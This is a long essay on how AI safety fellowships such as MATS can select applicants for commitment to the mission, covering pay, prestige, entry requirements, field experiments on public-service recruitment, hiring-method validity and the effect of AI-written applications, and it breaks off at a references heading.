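MATS used to say openly that it wanted applicants who were motivated by the mission. When it was still called SERI MATS, Kidd described the ideal applicant as having research experience, basic knowledge of the field and a strong motivation to work on alignment, particularly to reduce catastrophic risk. In summer 2026, MATS did not score motive separately when it assessed applicants for experimental work.

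Habryka agrees that people can often learn on the job which questions matter, but he is very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk. A MATS mentor in the same discussion would rather have technical researchers who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. The mentor said that concern about risk is sometimes a sign of this desire but is not the same thing. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session struck the mentor as shallow. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, producing only some blog posts, and chose the latest group of fellows for their willingness to do the same.

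Habryka replied that he had mainly been describing the people he would hire himself, who need to share his organisation's mission. He felt less strongly about the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme on the nature of intelligence. However, in a separate discussion of MATS's recruitment, a commenter said that people can satisfy curiosity and pride in good work more easily by building powerful AI than by building tools for safety research.

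The best argument for ignoring motive came from a commenter under Kuhn's post, who said that a customer buying a pizza doesn't care whether the cashier shares his views on diet, as long as the toppings are right. Similarly, a program that detects deception in AI models works equally well whoever wrote it. When selectors can check the work itself, they learn nothing more about its value from the author's motive. People can also fake a motive more easily than a working program. Another commenter thought that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mainly need people with the skill to help.

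Selectors who do look at motive may look for the wrong one. People in effective altruism often ask whether someone is "value-aligned", meaning they share the movement's principles. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, finds it plausible that Bankman-Fried was extremely value-aligned in this sense. Ngo thinks he lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement takes for granted. Commitment to the mission is therefore no evidence of honesty, and selectors need to consider the two separately.

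However, selectors can often check only whether a paper exists and whether its code runs. It may take years to learn whether the problem was worth studying, and even experts disagree about which problems are. One commenter in the Kidd thread thought that many MATS mentors now work on easy problems that will turn out to be useless, but Kidd disagreed. When nobody can check the choice of problem, a researcher who mainly wants status can pick an easy one unnoticed.

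Motive also matters in jobs with a lot of discretion. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year will make many decisions that nobody else examines, and no employer can write down in advance how to make them all. Fellows have discretion too, because they choose their next job. One commenter argued that an early-career programme can't control what its alumni do, so selecting and cultivating motives is its best way to influence them. Another noted that mentors may overlook this, because they need someone who can finish the current project.

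Suppose Ana would do 1.5 units of useful work a year and has a 60% chance of staying in AI safety, while Tom would do 1 unit and has a 90% chance of staying. Ana is the better choice for a three-month contract to build a testing tool. Over a career, both have the same expected output of 0.9 units of safety work a year, so Tom is the better choice if those who leave go into capabilities research and do any harm there.

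The field already judges some roles more strictly than others, but not always the right ones. The commenter from field-building complained that people welcome researchers motivated by interest or prestige, yet expect those who build organisations to be committed enough to accept low status. Several competent builders the commenter knew had lost interest in the field. Founders have more discretion than research engineers, so it is reasonable to ask more commitment of them, but there is much less reason to ask it of someone who organises events.

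A programme could write down its requirements for each role. It might ask a contract engineer only for honesty and good work. A research fellow would also need to prefer safety work to a better-paid capabilities job, and a founder or grantmaker would need to be willing to close a failing project even if it meant losing their own position.

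## Setting pay, prestige and entry requirements

Some people decide not to apply to a programme because of its pay, reputation or entry conditions. Economists call this self-selection. It can be useful because applicants know their own motives better than selectors do. If the terms deter people the programme would want to reject, selectors have fewer of them to identify.

In 2022, after FTX collapsed and donors had less money, Ryan Kidd of MATS proposed how safety programmes should set pay, prestige and entry requirements. Kidd worried that engineering bootcamps might mainly help their graduates get capabilities jobs. To put off people who would leave safety research afterwards, Kidd suggested offering about 30% less money than technology internships and slightly less prestige. Kidd also wanted bootcamps to require an introductory safety course, and research programmes to choose people who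 already knew machine learning, since they would learn fewer new skills that a capabilities team would pay for.

MATS was doing much of this by May 2023. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* explains that MATS deliberately made itself less attractive than comparable industry programmes. It paid much less than its median participant could have earned as an industry intern. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know the material of an introductory course. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and on safety forums and job boards, so most people who heard of it were already interested. That summer it added a Twitter post and a mention on the video channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. It expected somewhat weaker applicants as a result, but had not yet received large numbers of them.

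### When an applicant accepts

Let w be the programme's pay, m the value an applicant places on its mission, and r the value she places on its prestige and the career prospects it brings. If m and r are measured in the same units as pay, she accepts when w + m + r is at least her best outside offer. In the invented example below, the outside offer is 100 and the programme pays 70, following Kidd's proposal.

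| Applicant | w | m | r | Total | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 | Yes |
| Status-seeker | 70 | 0 | 40 | 110 | Yes |
| Status-seeker, if the programme is less prestigious | 70 | 0 | 20 | 90 | No |
| Mission-driven, but needs 90 in cash | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 | No, because she can't pay her bills |

The pay cut alone fails here. The status-seeker still comes if the programme's prestige is worth at least 30 to him, while a committed applicant with rent and childcare to pay stays away. Paying at least 50 but less than 60 would keep the status-seeker out without losing the first mission-driven applicant. But organisers don't know anyone's m or r, so they could easily miss this narrow range, and every further cut loses more people who need the cash.

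Reducing prestige would work better in this example, but organisers have little control over it. As MATS became more selective, a place there probably began to look more impressive on a CV, whether MATS wanted that or not. If r rises from 40 to 60 for the status-seeker, pay has to fall below 40 to deter him.

The effect of a given salary also depends on what people could earn elsewhere. MATS paid substantially more than comparable academic jobs. A doctoral student whose alternative is a university stipend of 50 would accept 70 even if she cared nothing for the mission or the prestige. The salary that costs an engineer 30 gives her an extra 20, so her acceptance isn't evidence of her motives.

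### What entry requirements cost applicants

A long application or a required course sorts people by how much time they are willing to spend. Suppose the outside offer of 100 stands for $30,000 over three months, so one unit is $300. A place that pays 70 leaves the mission-driven applicant 20 units ($6,000) better off than her outside offer, and the status-seeker 10 units ($3,000) better off than his. If each expects a 5% chance of getting in, applying is worth $300 to her and $150 to him. If both value their time at $40 an hour, a six-hour application costs each of them $240, so only she applies.

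A careerist who thinks he has a 20% chance of success will still apply, because applying is worth $600 to him. So a long form puts off people who doubt their ability, including committed ones, but does little to stop a confident careerist. It also takes applicants less effort than it did in 2023, since a language model can now draft the answers.

A required course is a better filter in one respect, because someone who cares about AI safety has often taken it already. Otherwise, the forty hours of study would take $1,600 worth of time, more than either applicant would spend on a 5% chance. The requirement is hardest on capable people who have only just become interested, such as a professor who first read about AI risk last month. A programme that wants experienced newcomers could let them take the course after admission.

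Requirements based on commitment also exclude people who are still making up their minds. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd later defended joining MATS without a settled plan. Kidd thinks someone who doesn't know what to do can reasonably try work that a fair number of experts consider worthwhile, learn one subfield well and pick up others from their peers. Kidd also thinks this is common at MATS and a good thing. In the example's terms, m can change, so an applicant who values the mission at 10 on arrival may value it at 40 three months later.

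### The economics of mission-motivated workers

A standard economic model explains why committed people can cost an employer less. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models a project that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to a worker who shares the mission. The employer pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. The probability of success equals the worker's effort e, which costs her e²/2. On top of the fixed wage, she gains e(b + θ) − e²/2 on average. This is largest when e = b + θ, so she works harder for the same bonus if she cares about the result.

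When the worker has no good alternative and values success (θ) less than the employer does (π), the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. If π is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time.

A good outside offer raises the bonus the employer has to pay. If another job would leave the worker better off than the fixed wage alone by an amount u, and u is large enough to affect the bonus, the bonus has to be √(2u) − θ. If u is 0.18, the committed worker needs a bonus of 0.4, twice as much as before, and the other worker needs 0.6, which is everything the employer gains from success. The employer can still pay the committed worker θ less, but both bonuses now depend on what profit-seeking firms offer. When AI companies raise pay, safety organisations have to raise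 theirs even if their staff are as committed as ever. METR's rising salaries fit this prediction.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can already see which workers share their mission, so their model does not show that low pay reveals who is committed. The model also concerns a bonus for success, whereas fellowships pay a fixed stipend. Committed people care about particular missions, and a researcher who thinks interpretability is the central problem may not value a place on a policy project. In an extension of the model, the employer and worker agree on a mission halfway between their preferences, and the worker then works harder for a smaller bonus. This suggests that a fellowship that can't match company pay could instead give fellows more say over their projects.

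### Three field experiments

AI safety programmes don't seem to have tested any of this by randomly varying the terms they advertise for the same place. Economists have run such tests for public service jobs in poorer countries.

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its most deprived municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied an experiment in which the advertised salary was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at another 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that included a reasoning test and a questionnaire about their motivation for public service. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, and they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test and about 0.09 higher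 on the questionnaire.

The result for ability is more convincing than the one for motivation. People can easily agree with statements about civic duty, and applicants at the better-paid sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, though about as likely to have volunteered. Dal Bó and colleagues measured who applied and who took the job, but not how well they did it.

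An experiment in Zambia did follow people into work. In 2010 the government created a civil service job for community health workers, who would visit rural households and refer people to clinics. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group urged people to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed routes to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other group asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set, so the experiment varied r but not w.

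The researchers surveyed 1,585 applicants who came for interviews. Those who had seen the career posters had better exam results (24.8 points against 23.3), and 25% of them hoped for a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19% of the others. They scored slightly lower on concern for the community, but the difference could be due to chance. Among applicants with the best exam results, the two groups were about equally concerned for the community. The selection panels favoured high scorers, so the people they hired from the career group were more able and no less concerned for the community.

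All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences between the groups should come from who had applied. The career group made 29% more household visits, held twice as many community meetings, and was no more likely to leave. In the areas where they worked, 25% fewer young children were underweight.

In Uganda, by contrast, the prospect of more money did harm. The charity BRAC recruits women as part-time promoters to give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings that BRAC advertised to 4,863 potential applicants in 2012. Each leaflet gave one of three figures for a promoter's monthly earnings: up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000. All three described the same job, in which earnings varied widely.

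*Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants but discouraged people with strong social motives. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. After two years, about a third of the recruits who were shown that figure had quit, compared with about a fifth of those shown the lowest. Recruits shown the lowest figure also carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

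Some of those who quit may have been disappointed by their earnings. Few promoters earned anything like 200,000 shillings. Ashraf and colleagues attribute a 14-point gap in Deserranno's dropout rates to promoters earning less than they expected, and the gap between these two groups is the same size. Programmes can avoid such disappointment by advertising what most participants will receive.

### Why the results differ

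One reason is that the Ugandan women used the pay to work out what the job was. Deserranno showed the same leaflets to a separate group of 6,845 women and asked some of them about the work. About 40% of the comparison group thought earning money mattered more in the job than improving health, and the highest pay figure raised that share by 7 percentage points. Either view was reasonable, since the job combined selling with health visits. BRAC has since played down the money in its recruitment and put more emphasis on volunteering. Good pay is less of a risk for a fellowship with a clear purpose, but an advertisement that opens with the salary and the companies that hire its alumni could give a similar impression.

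The employers also differed in how much choice they had. In Uganda, BRAC had two or three applicants for each job. In Zambia, panels interviewed nearly five applicants for each job and could pick the most able. The career posters had not reduced concern for the community among the most able applicants, but if the panels had chosen at random, they might well have hired less caring people. AI safety fellowships have far more applicants per place, but a larger pool helps only if selectors can tell who is best, and MATS's own data suggest that they can do so only roughly.

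Dal Bó and colleagues offer a third explanation. Their acceptance condition is nearly the same as the one above, but leaves out prestige. In their model, higher pay lowers average motivation if people's motivation is unrelated to what they could earn elsewhere, but can raise it if more motivated people could also earn more elsewhere. For example, suppose three people value the mission at 10, 30 and 50 and could earn 60, 100 and 140 elsewhere. A job paying 70 attracts the first two. Raising the pay to 90 also attracts the third, who is the most committed and could earn the most elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether more committed AI researchers also have higher earning power. This might be true of people who spent years learning machine learning in order to work on safety, but probably not of undergraduates.

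Ashraf and colleagues make a related argument about the most able applicants. Someone who could earn 150 elsewhere but accepts a place on a programme paying 70, with prestige worth 40 to her, must value the mission at 40 or more. This is encouraging for programmes that attract excellent people with modest pay. But she may accept without caring about the mission at all if the place pays 110, or if it pays 70 and the prestige is worth 80 to her.

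### How far the experiments apply to AI research

These jobs paid between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars a month, in places with little other work. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and about half of the Zambians with the required education had no paid work. Many applicants to AI safety jobs have excellent alternatives, so a pay cut is more likely to drive them away. Supervisors in Zambia could also count household visits within months, whereas an AI safety employer may take years to discover that good pay has attracted the wrong people.

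The largest difference between Zambian health work and AI safety is where ambitious recruits can go next. A Zambian health worker who wanted promotion could become a nurse, and her patients would still benefit. By 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for further professional training. An ambitious AI safety fellow can move to a capabilities team, which might do harm of a kind that none of the three experiments measured. The Zambian result is therefore better evidence for creating senior jobs within AI safety than for advertising a fellowship as a way into any AI company.

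There are also limits to what recruitment terms can achieve. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone. They found "no good news" about improving services through recruitment, but community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference and did little to crowd out other motives.

The experiments give a programme good reason to expect that higher pay will attract people with better alternatives. They do not settle whether those people will be less committed. Higher pay appeared to attract less committed applicants in Uganda but not in Mexico, and the Zambian experiment did not vary pay.

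### Prestige as bait

People in AI safety were already arguing about prestige when the field was much smaller. In a review of 2020's alignment research, Larks described a cycle by which the field might succeed. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who want to help or who enjoy a puzzle. These people solve some of the problems and earn credibility and prestige, which attract still more people.

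In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint considered this model completely wrong. Flint believed that growth, by default, makes deep research harder because most people can't ignore the mess that accumulates around them in a large field, as in a large company or computer program. Flint accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted growth to be a by-product of aiming for depth.

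In the discussion that followed, Flint distinguished two ways of growing the field. Flint would help anyone who asked how to contribute, whatever their skill, and saw no need to judge their motives, because people who didn't really want to help would drift away. But Flint objected to using incentives such as prestige, which bring in people with little interest in the problem and may also tempt people already doing useful work to pursue recognition instead. Admission tests can't prevent the second harm, because those people are already in the field.

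A commenter called Linda worried that people who joined because AI safety had become cool might take over the field and change its focus. But Linda also thought that the field needed respectability to have any influence, and that some people who care about safety are too agreeable to work on it until others approve. A little prestige makes these people more willing to join. If someone has an outside offer of 100 and values the mission at 40, but would lose 20 in her family's and colleagues' esteem by working in an obscure field, her r is −20. At a pay of 70, her total is 90 and she declines. Once the field is respectable enough that she neither gains nor loses esteem by joining, her r is zero, her total is 110, and she accepts.

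Linda therefore wanted to bring in as many committed people as possible early, so that they could shape the field before the others arrived. She and Flint mostly agreed in the end, although she expected the overall effect of prestige to be complicated. That seems right, because a programme becomes respectable enough for agreeable applicants to join well before it is famous enough to attract status-seekers. A programme needs a good enough reputation that joining it doesn't hurt someone's career, but it gains much less from being the most impressive name on their CV.

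Organisers can also influence which jobs a programme's prestige helps people get. A reference from a respected safety researcher helps most with safety jobs, while a famous logo or a certificate in machine-learning engineering helps just as much with capabilities jobs. In 2022 the organisers of a machine-learning bootcamp worried that some applicants would fake an interest in alignment to get free training, and planned to filter them out using references and an introductory course. They could also have taught less general engineering and more safety research, which would have made the bootcamp less valuable to those applicants.

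### Paying well in 2026

Programmes now pay far more than Kidd's proposal assumed. Anthropic's fellows earn nearly $17,000 a month, more than twice the MATS stipend, and senior people can earn much more at METR or in the Anthropic Residency. Part of the case for a discount was that money was scarce, which is no longer true for many programmes.

Cutting stipends also saves little compared with the other costs of a fellowship. Cutting MATS's stipend by 30% would save about $5,800 per fellow over three months, less than a tenth of what a technical place can cost. A cut is therefore worth making only if it improves the selection of fellows.

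Good pay can also make up for other drawbacks of a job. The Mexican programme assigned successful applicants to municipalities at random. When the job was less than 100 kilometres from home, about 80% of those the recruiters reached accepted it at either wage. When it was more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower wage but stayed near 80% at the higher one. An AI safety programme that asks experienced people to move to Berkeley or London faces a similar problem, and low pay may select for those who find it easiest to move rather than those who care most.

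But higher pay attracts more people who want the money. Suppose 100 mission-driven people are interested in a programme, and 40 of them need at least 90 in pay. Another 100 people are status-seekers with an r of 40, and 100 more have no interest in the mission and value the prestige at 15. If the programme pays 70, 60 of the mission-driven people and all 100 status-seekers apply. If it pays 90, all 300 people apply. Selectors pass 80% of the mission-driven applicants and 20% of the others, then fill the places at random from those who pass.

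| Terms | Mission-driven people who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven fellows, 50 places | Mission-driven fellows, 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of 70 | 48 | 20 | 35 | 48, with 32 places empty |
| Pay of 90 | 80 | 40 | 33 | 67 |
| Pay of 70, plus 20 for those who need it | 80 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

With 50 places, raising everyone's pay reduces the number of mission-driven fellows slightly. With 100 places, it raises that number from 48 to 67, but also the number of others from 20 to 33. Higher pay is therefore most useful for posts that employers struggle to fill, such as senior operations jobs, and least useful for junior research fellowships that already turn away good people. Higher pay would still help a full programme if the 40 people who need the money were more able than the rest, as experienced professionals may be.

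Paying extra only to those who need it gives the best result in both cases, provided that status-seekers don't claim the supplement too. The programme could base the supplement on something verifiable, such as dependent children or moving costs, but it would then have to ask applicants about their private lives.

A programme could also reserve part of the pay for people who stay in the field. Suppose it pays 55 during the fellowship and another 20 a year later to anyone then working in AI safety. A mission-driven applicant who thinks she has an 80% chance of staying values the later payment at 16, so her total is 55 + 16 + 40 + 10 = 121 and she accepts. A status-seeker who plans to leave gets 55 + 40 = 95 and declines. This works only if alumni can't easily stretch the programme's definition of AI safety work. Delaying part of the pay also means that anyone short of cash now would need a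 supplement even more.

These refinements suit a fellowship better than a senior job. An operations director with a family and a good salary elsewhere is unlikely to accept 55 now and a promise of 20. An employer may have to offer her close to the market rate, and would then learn almost nothing about her motives from her acceptance.

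## Judging motives from applications, interviews and references

When pay and entry conditions don't reveal applicants' motives, selectors have to judge them from what applicants write, say and have done. Most of the selectors' tools come from ordinary hiring, where employers use them to predict who will do a job well, and weren't designed to find out why a person wants the job.

### What hiring research measures

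Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. As with MATS's coding test, researchers usually know the performance only of people who got in, which makes a method look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers applied the same large correction for this to every study, even though about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whose scores usually need little or no correction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore lowered many of the accepted figures.

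The validities below come from the follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column converts each validity into the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score will perform better, assuming scores and performance follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Validity | Higher scorer performs better |
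|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample | .33 | 61% |
| Integrity test | .31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | .07 | 52% |

These are averages, and results vary a lot between employers. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview would have a validity below .18. Knowledge tests and work samples suit applicants who already have the skills, so they are less useful to a fellowship that teaches those skills.

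All these figures measure performance, not motive. A careerist who wants a strong reference may work hard throughout a fellowship and then join a capabilities team. His mentor would rate him highly, and in a study like this he would count as a success for whichever method had selected him.

No published study seems to have tested whether judgements of AI safety applicants' motives predict what they do later. MATS has come closest. In summer 2026 it scored applicants on how they prioritised AI risks, and its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines whether this improves on its main score. By itself, the score only weakly predicted mentors' choices. An applicant whom mentors ranked outscored one they did not rank about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But someone can share MATS's view of which risks matter without caring much about them, and a mentor's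 choice is not evidence of what a fellow will do in two years.

Dutch medical schools provide a fuller comparison because they admitted students by both routes while replacing a lottery weighted by school grades with selection. Wouters (2017), in *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, found no lasting difference in motivation between the two groups. Selected students reported stronger motivation than lottery students in their first year, but were no more likely to be studying out of real interest rather than because of pressure or rewards. *Motivation of medical students* reports that the gap was largest among those selected most recently, so being chosen may itself have raised their motivation for a while. The schools selected on much more than motive, so the comparison tests their whole procedure.

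### Written questions

Many application forms ask why the applicant wants to work on AI safety. The answers mostly show whether applicants know what selectors hope to hear. *A qualitative analysis of statements on motivation of applicants for medical school* (Wouters, Bakker and colleagues, 2014) examined 96 statements of up to 200 words from applicants to a Dutch medical programme. Interest in the subject or personal values made up 75.4% of the reasons given by applicants who won places and 74.9% of those given by applicants who did not. Wouters and colleagues later interviewed secondary-school students, who had no place at stake, and the students also mentioned prestige and high salaries.

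Selectors learn more by asking about something the applicant did. They might write, "Describe a time when you changed your mind about which work on AI would be useful. What did you do differently afterwards?" A strong applicant might answer that she spent two months on an interpretability method, found that it failed on a second model, published the failure and moved to evaluations, and include a link to the write-up. A weak applicant might answer that a book about superintelligence changed his life and that he has been passionate about alignment ever since. He may be as sincere as she is, but selectors can't check his answer.

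Written questions take programmes little effort to set but can take up a lot of applicants' time. Pivotal, a research fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants, says its main form should take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. If everyone applies to three mentors, the roughly 33 applicants for each place could together spend up to about 80 hours on their forms.

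### How language models weaken written applications

A carefully tailored letter used to be evidence about an applicant partly because it took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs such as coding. Before language models became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who put more effort into their letters were also more likely to finish the job successfully. Once workers could generate tailored letters with language models, employers valued them much less, and the letters no longer predicted success.

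Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation concerns ability in short freelance jobs, but a letter about motive has the same weakness, because a language model can write a convincing account of concern about AI risk for anyone.

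Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and employers' replies fell by 52%, even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. In AI safety, selectors who stop relying on written answers could similarly turn to earlier fellowships and personal recommendations, which a capable outsider doesn't have.

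*Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation of their priorities looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human. MATS could not tell whether reviewers penalised the style or these applicants were weaker. The detector also makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use a model only to correct their English.

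Other selectors report the same pattern. *Lateral workshop applications*, an organiser's account of one selection round, reports that applications produced by language models consistently did worse because the models made applicants sound alike in tone and reasoning. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, a grantmaker who funds research on AI systems that accept correction treats AI-sounding prose as a red flag, and feels bad about doing so. The grantmaker spends the most time on applications that might be either very promising or an attempt at deception. AI safety recruiters interviewed in 2026 also described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be authentic. One had spoken to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

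These accounts probably exaggerate how badly AI-written applications do, because selectors notice the clumsy ones and may accept good ones without realising that AI wrote them. *Labor market signals* (2026), which draws on two field experiments, reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. A programme should say which uses of AI it allows. It shouldn't treat polished prose as a sign of commitment, or a flag from an AI detector as a sign of dishonesty.

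Programmes also use language models to read applications. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicants whom a mentor later ranked. But it recommended advancing 91% of all the applicant-mentor pairs it considered, so a high figure was likely. Mentors ranked only 3% of the applicants it recommended to them. Such a model can remove some clear mismatches, but these figures are no evidence that it can judge motives.

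### Questionnaires about character

A questionnaire is easy to add to a form, but applicants can easily tell which answers look good. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 studies in which people took a test once as applicants and once when little depended on it. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the increase in conscientiousness as 0.59 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 72nd percentile. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) found a similar gap of 0.45 between applicants and non-applicants, though the pattern was different for jobs such as sales. People apparently exaggerate whatever they think the employer wants, so applicants to an AI safety programme would presumably exaggerate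 their concern about AI.

Exaggeration does harm mainly because some people do it more than others. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared matched studies and found that personality tests had a validity of .27 when little was at stake and .12 when a job was at stake. The drop was smaller in unmatched studies, from .17 to .13.

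ITB Academic Tests, which develops admissions tests, considers existing methods of catching fakers disappointing and prefers to prevent faking. Warnings reduce faking by about 0.31 standard deviations, though they may worry honest people who are hard on themselves. Another method makes applicants choose between two equally attractive statements, such as being a reliable team player and being an effective problem-solver. This would be difficult to do for motive, because everyone can see the right answer when the choice is between reducing AI risk and becoming well known.

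Integrity tests cover honesty, rule-breaking and attitudes to theft. Estimates of their validity for job performance vary widely. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, an older analysis, put it at .41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) put it at .15, with .27 in studies by companies that publish the tests and .12 in studies by other researchers. The tests predicted misconduct better (.32), but the validity was .42 for misconduct that employees reported themselves and .15 for misconduct in employers' records. The validity was only .09 for predicting who leaves a job, which should matter most to a fellowship that fears losing people to capabilities work.

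### Past unpaid or costly work

Work that applicants did before they had a place to compete for is better evidence of motive, because it took their own time or money. A programme could ask what they have done about AI risk that nobody paid them or asked them to do. A strong applicant might be a nurse who spent Sunday evenings for three months repeating a published evaluation, found an error and can show the emails she sent the researchers about it. A weak applicant lists four hackathons and a course certificate but cannot name anything he learned or anyone who used his work.

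Careerists do unpaid work too, since an internship or a popular open-source project may lead to a job. Selectors should therefore give more weight to work that helped someone else or did little for the applicant's CV, such as checking another person's results or publishing a failed experiment. With AI, an applicant can now produce a large code repository in a weekend, but inventing a year of correspondence with people who used it is much harder.

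This evidence favours people with savings and spare time. Wouters found the same problem in medicine, where applicants with no relatives in the profession struggled to get the healthcare experience that schools expected. Selectors can allow for this by asking how much free time an applicant had. Three hours a week from a parent with a full-time job may show more commitment than a summer from a student whose parents paid the rent.

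Hiring research supports scoring applicants on facts about their past, provided the employer has data to guide the scoring. Sackett and colleagues give questionnaires about these facts a validity of .38 when employers weight the answers by how well each has predicted performance, but .22 when they choose the weights by judgement, as AI safety programmes currently must.

### Tests of basic knowledge

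Someone who had attended two MATS cohorts proposed, in a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, that applicants answer basic alignment questions without internet access. For example, they would explain why a system trained by reinforcement learning might develop a drive for power, or why training might give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences.

A strong applicant might answer the question about power by saying that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with many tasks. Training on varied tasks could therefore produce a general tendency to acquire these things, though this depends on whether the tasks reward acquiring them. A weak applicant might say that an intelligent machine would naturally want to survive and dominate, as people do, without explaining why training would produce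 such a desire.

The test measures whether an applicant has thought about the problem. A capabilities researcher could pass easily, and a careerist could prepare for it in a weekend, while a committed newcomer might fail. It is therefore better as a minimum standard than for ranking applicants, and a newcomer who fails could retake it after a short course.

Supervision is essential because applicants could otherwise misuse AI tools. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that MATS's test of research taste had a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants who did. Supervising 600 applicants by video, in half-hour sessions of 20, would take 15 hours, and marking their answers at five minutes each would take another 50. Giving fellows the same test at the end of each cohort would also help settle Habryka and Kidd's disagreement about how many fellows can explain why AI might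 be an existential risk.

### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score each answer against a written guide. Structured interviews predict performance much better than free conversation. To assess motive, interviewers could ask, "Tell me about a time when the most useful work was not the best work for your career. What did you do?"

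A strong applicant might say that she spent the last month of an internship correcting errors in her team's data, and so missed a deadline for her own paper. She can say how many records were wrong, who disagreed with her and whom the interviewers should ask about it. A weak applicant might say that he always puts impact first and would never work for an AI company, which is a promise about a choice he has not yet faced. A third applicant may reply that she has never had to make such a choice, which is quite likely at 21. The interviewers should then record that they have no evidence about her motives, rather than give her a low score.

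Applicants can rehearse a story, invent one or, in a remote interview, read an answer from a language model. Follow-up questions about details make this harder but not impossible. If two people interview each of 200 applicants for 45 minutes, the interviews take 300 hours of staff time, so most programmes will have to interview only a shortlist.

AI safety organisations do not always ask about conduct. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Such questions can favour a careerist who has picked up the vocabulary at a few social events over a civil servant who has worried about AI for years but never heard the terms.

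### Work samples

A work sample is a small piece of the job. It mainly measures skill, but a programme can design one that also shows how applicants handle awkward facts. Applicants might get the results of eight test runs, two of which contradict the main finding, and half an hour to summarise them for a funder. A strong applicant reports the two runs near the beginning and suggests how to find out what happened, while a weak one gives the average without mentioning them.

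This tests honesty and care, which a person can have without any interest in the mission. An applicant who suspects a trap may also be more careful than usual. Still, a programme has reason to reject someone who hides inconvenient results, whatever their motive.

Language models can do many such tasks, so some programmes now give applicants one to use. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test in which applicants wrote evaluations of a model's output with help from an AI assistant. The applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant frustrating. That test and a research-taste test took about an hour and a half each. One senior professional interviewed in 2026 spent much longer applying for a job managing a small team, going through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Programmes should pay applicants for tests longer than an hour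 or two, which would also give programmes a reason to keep tests short.

### References

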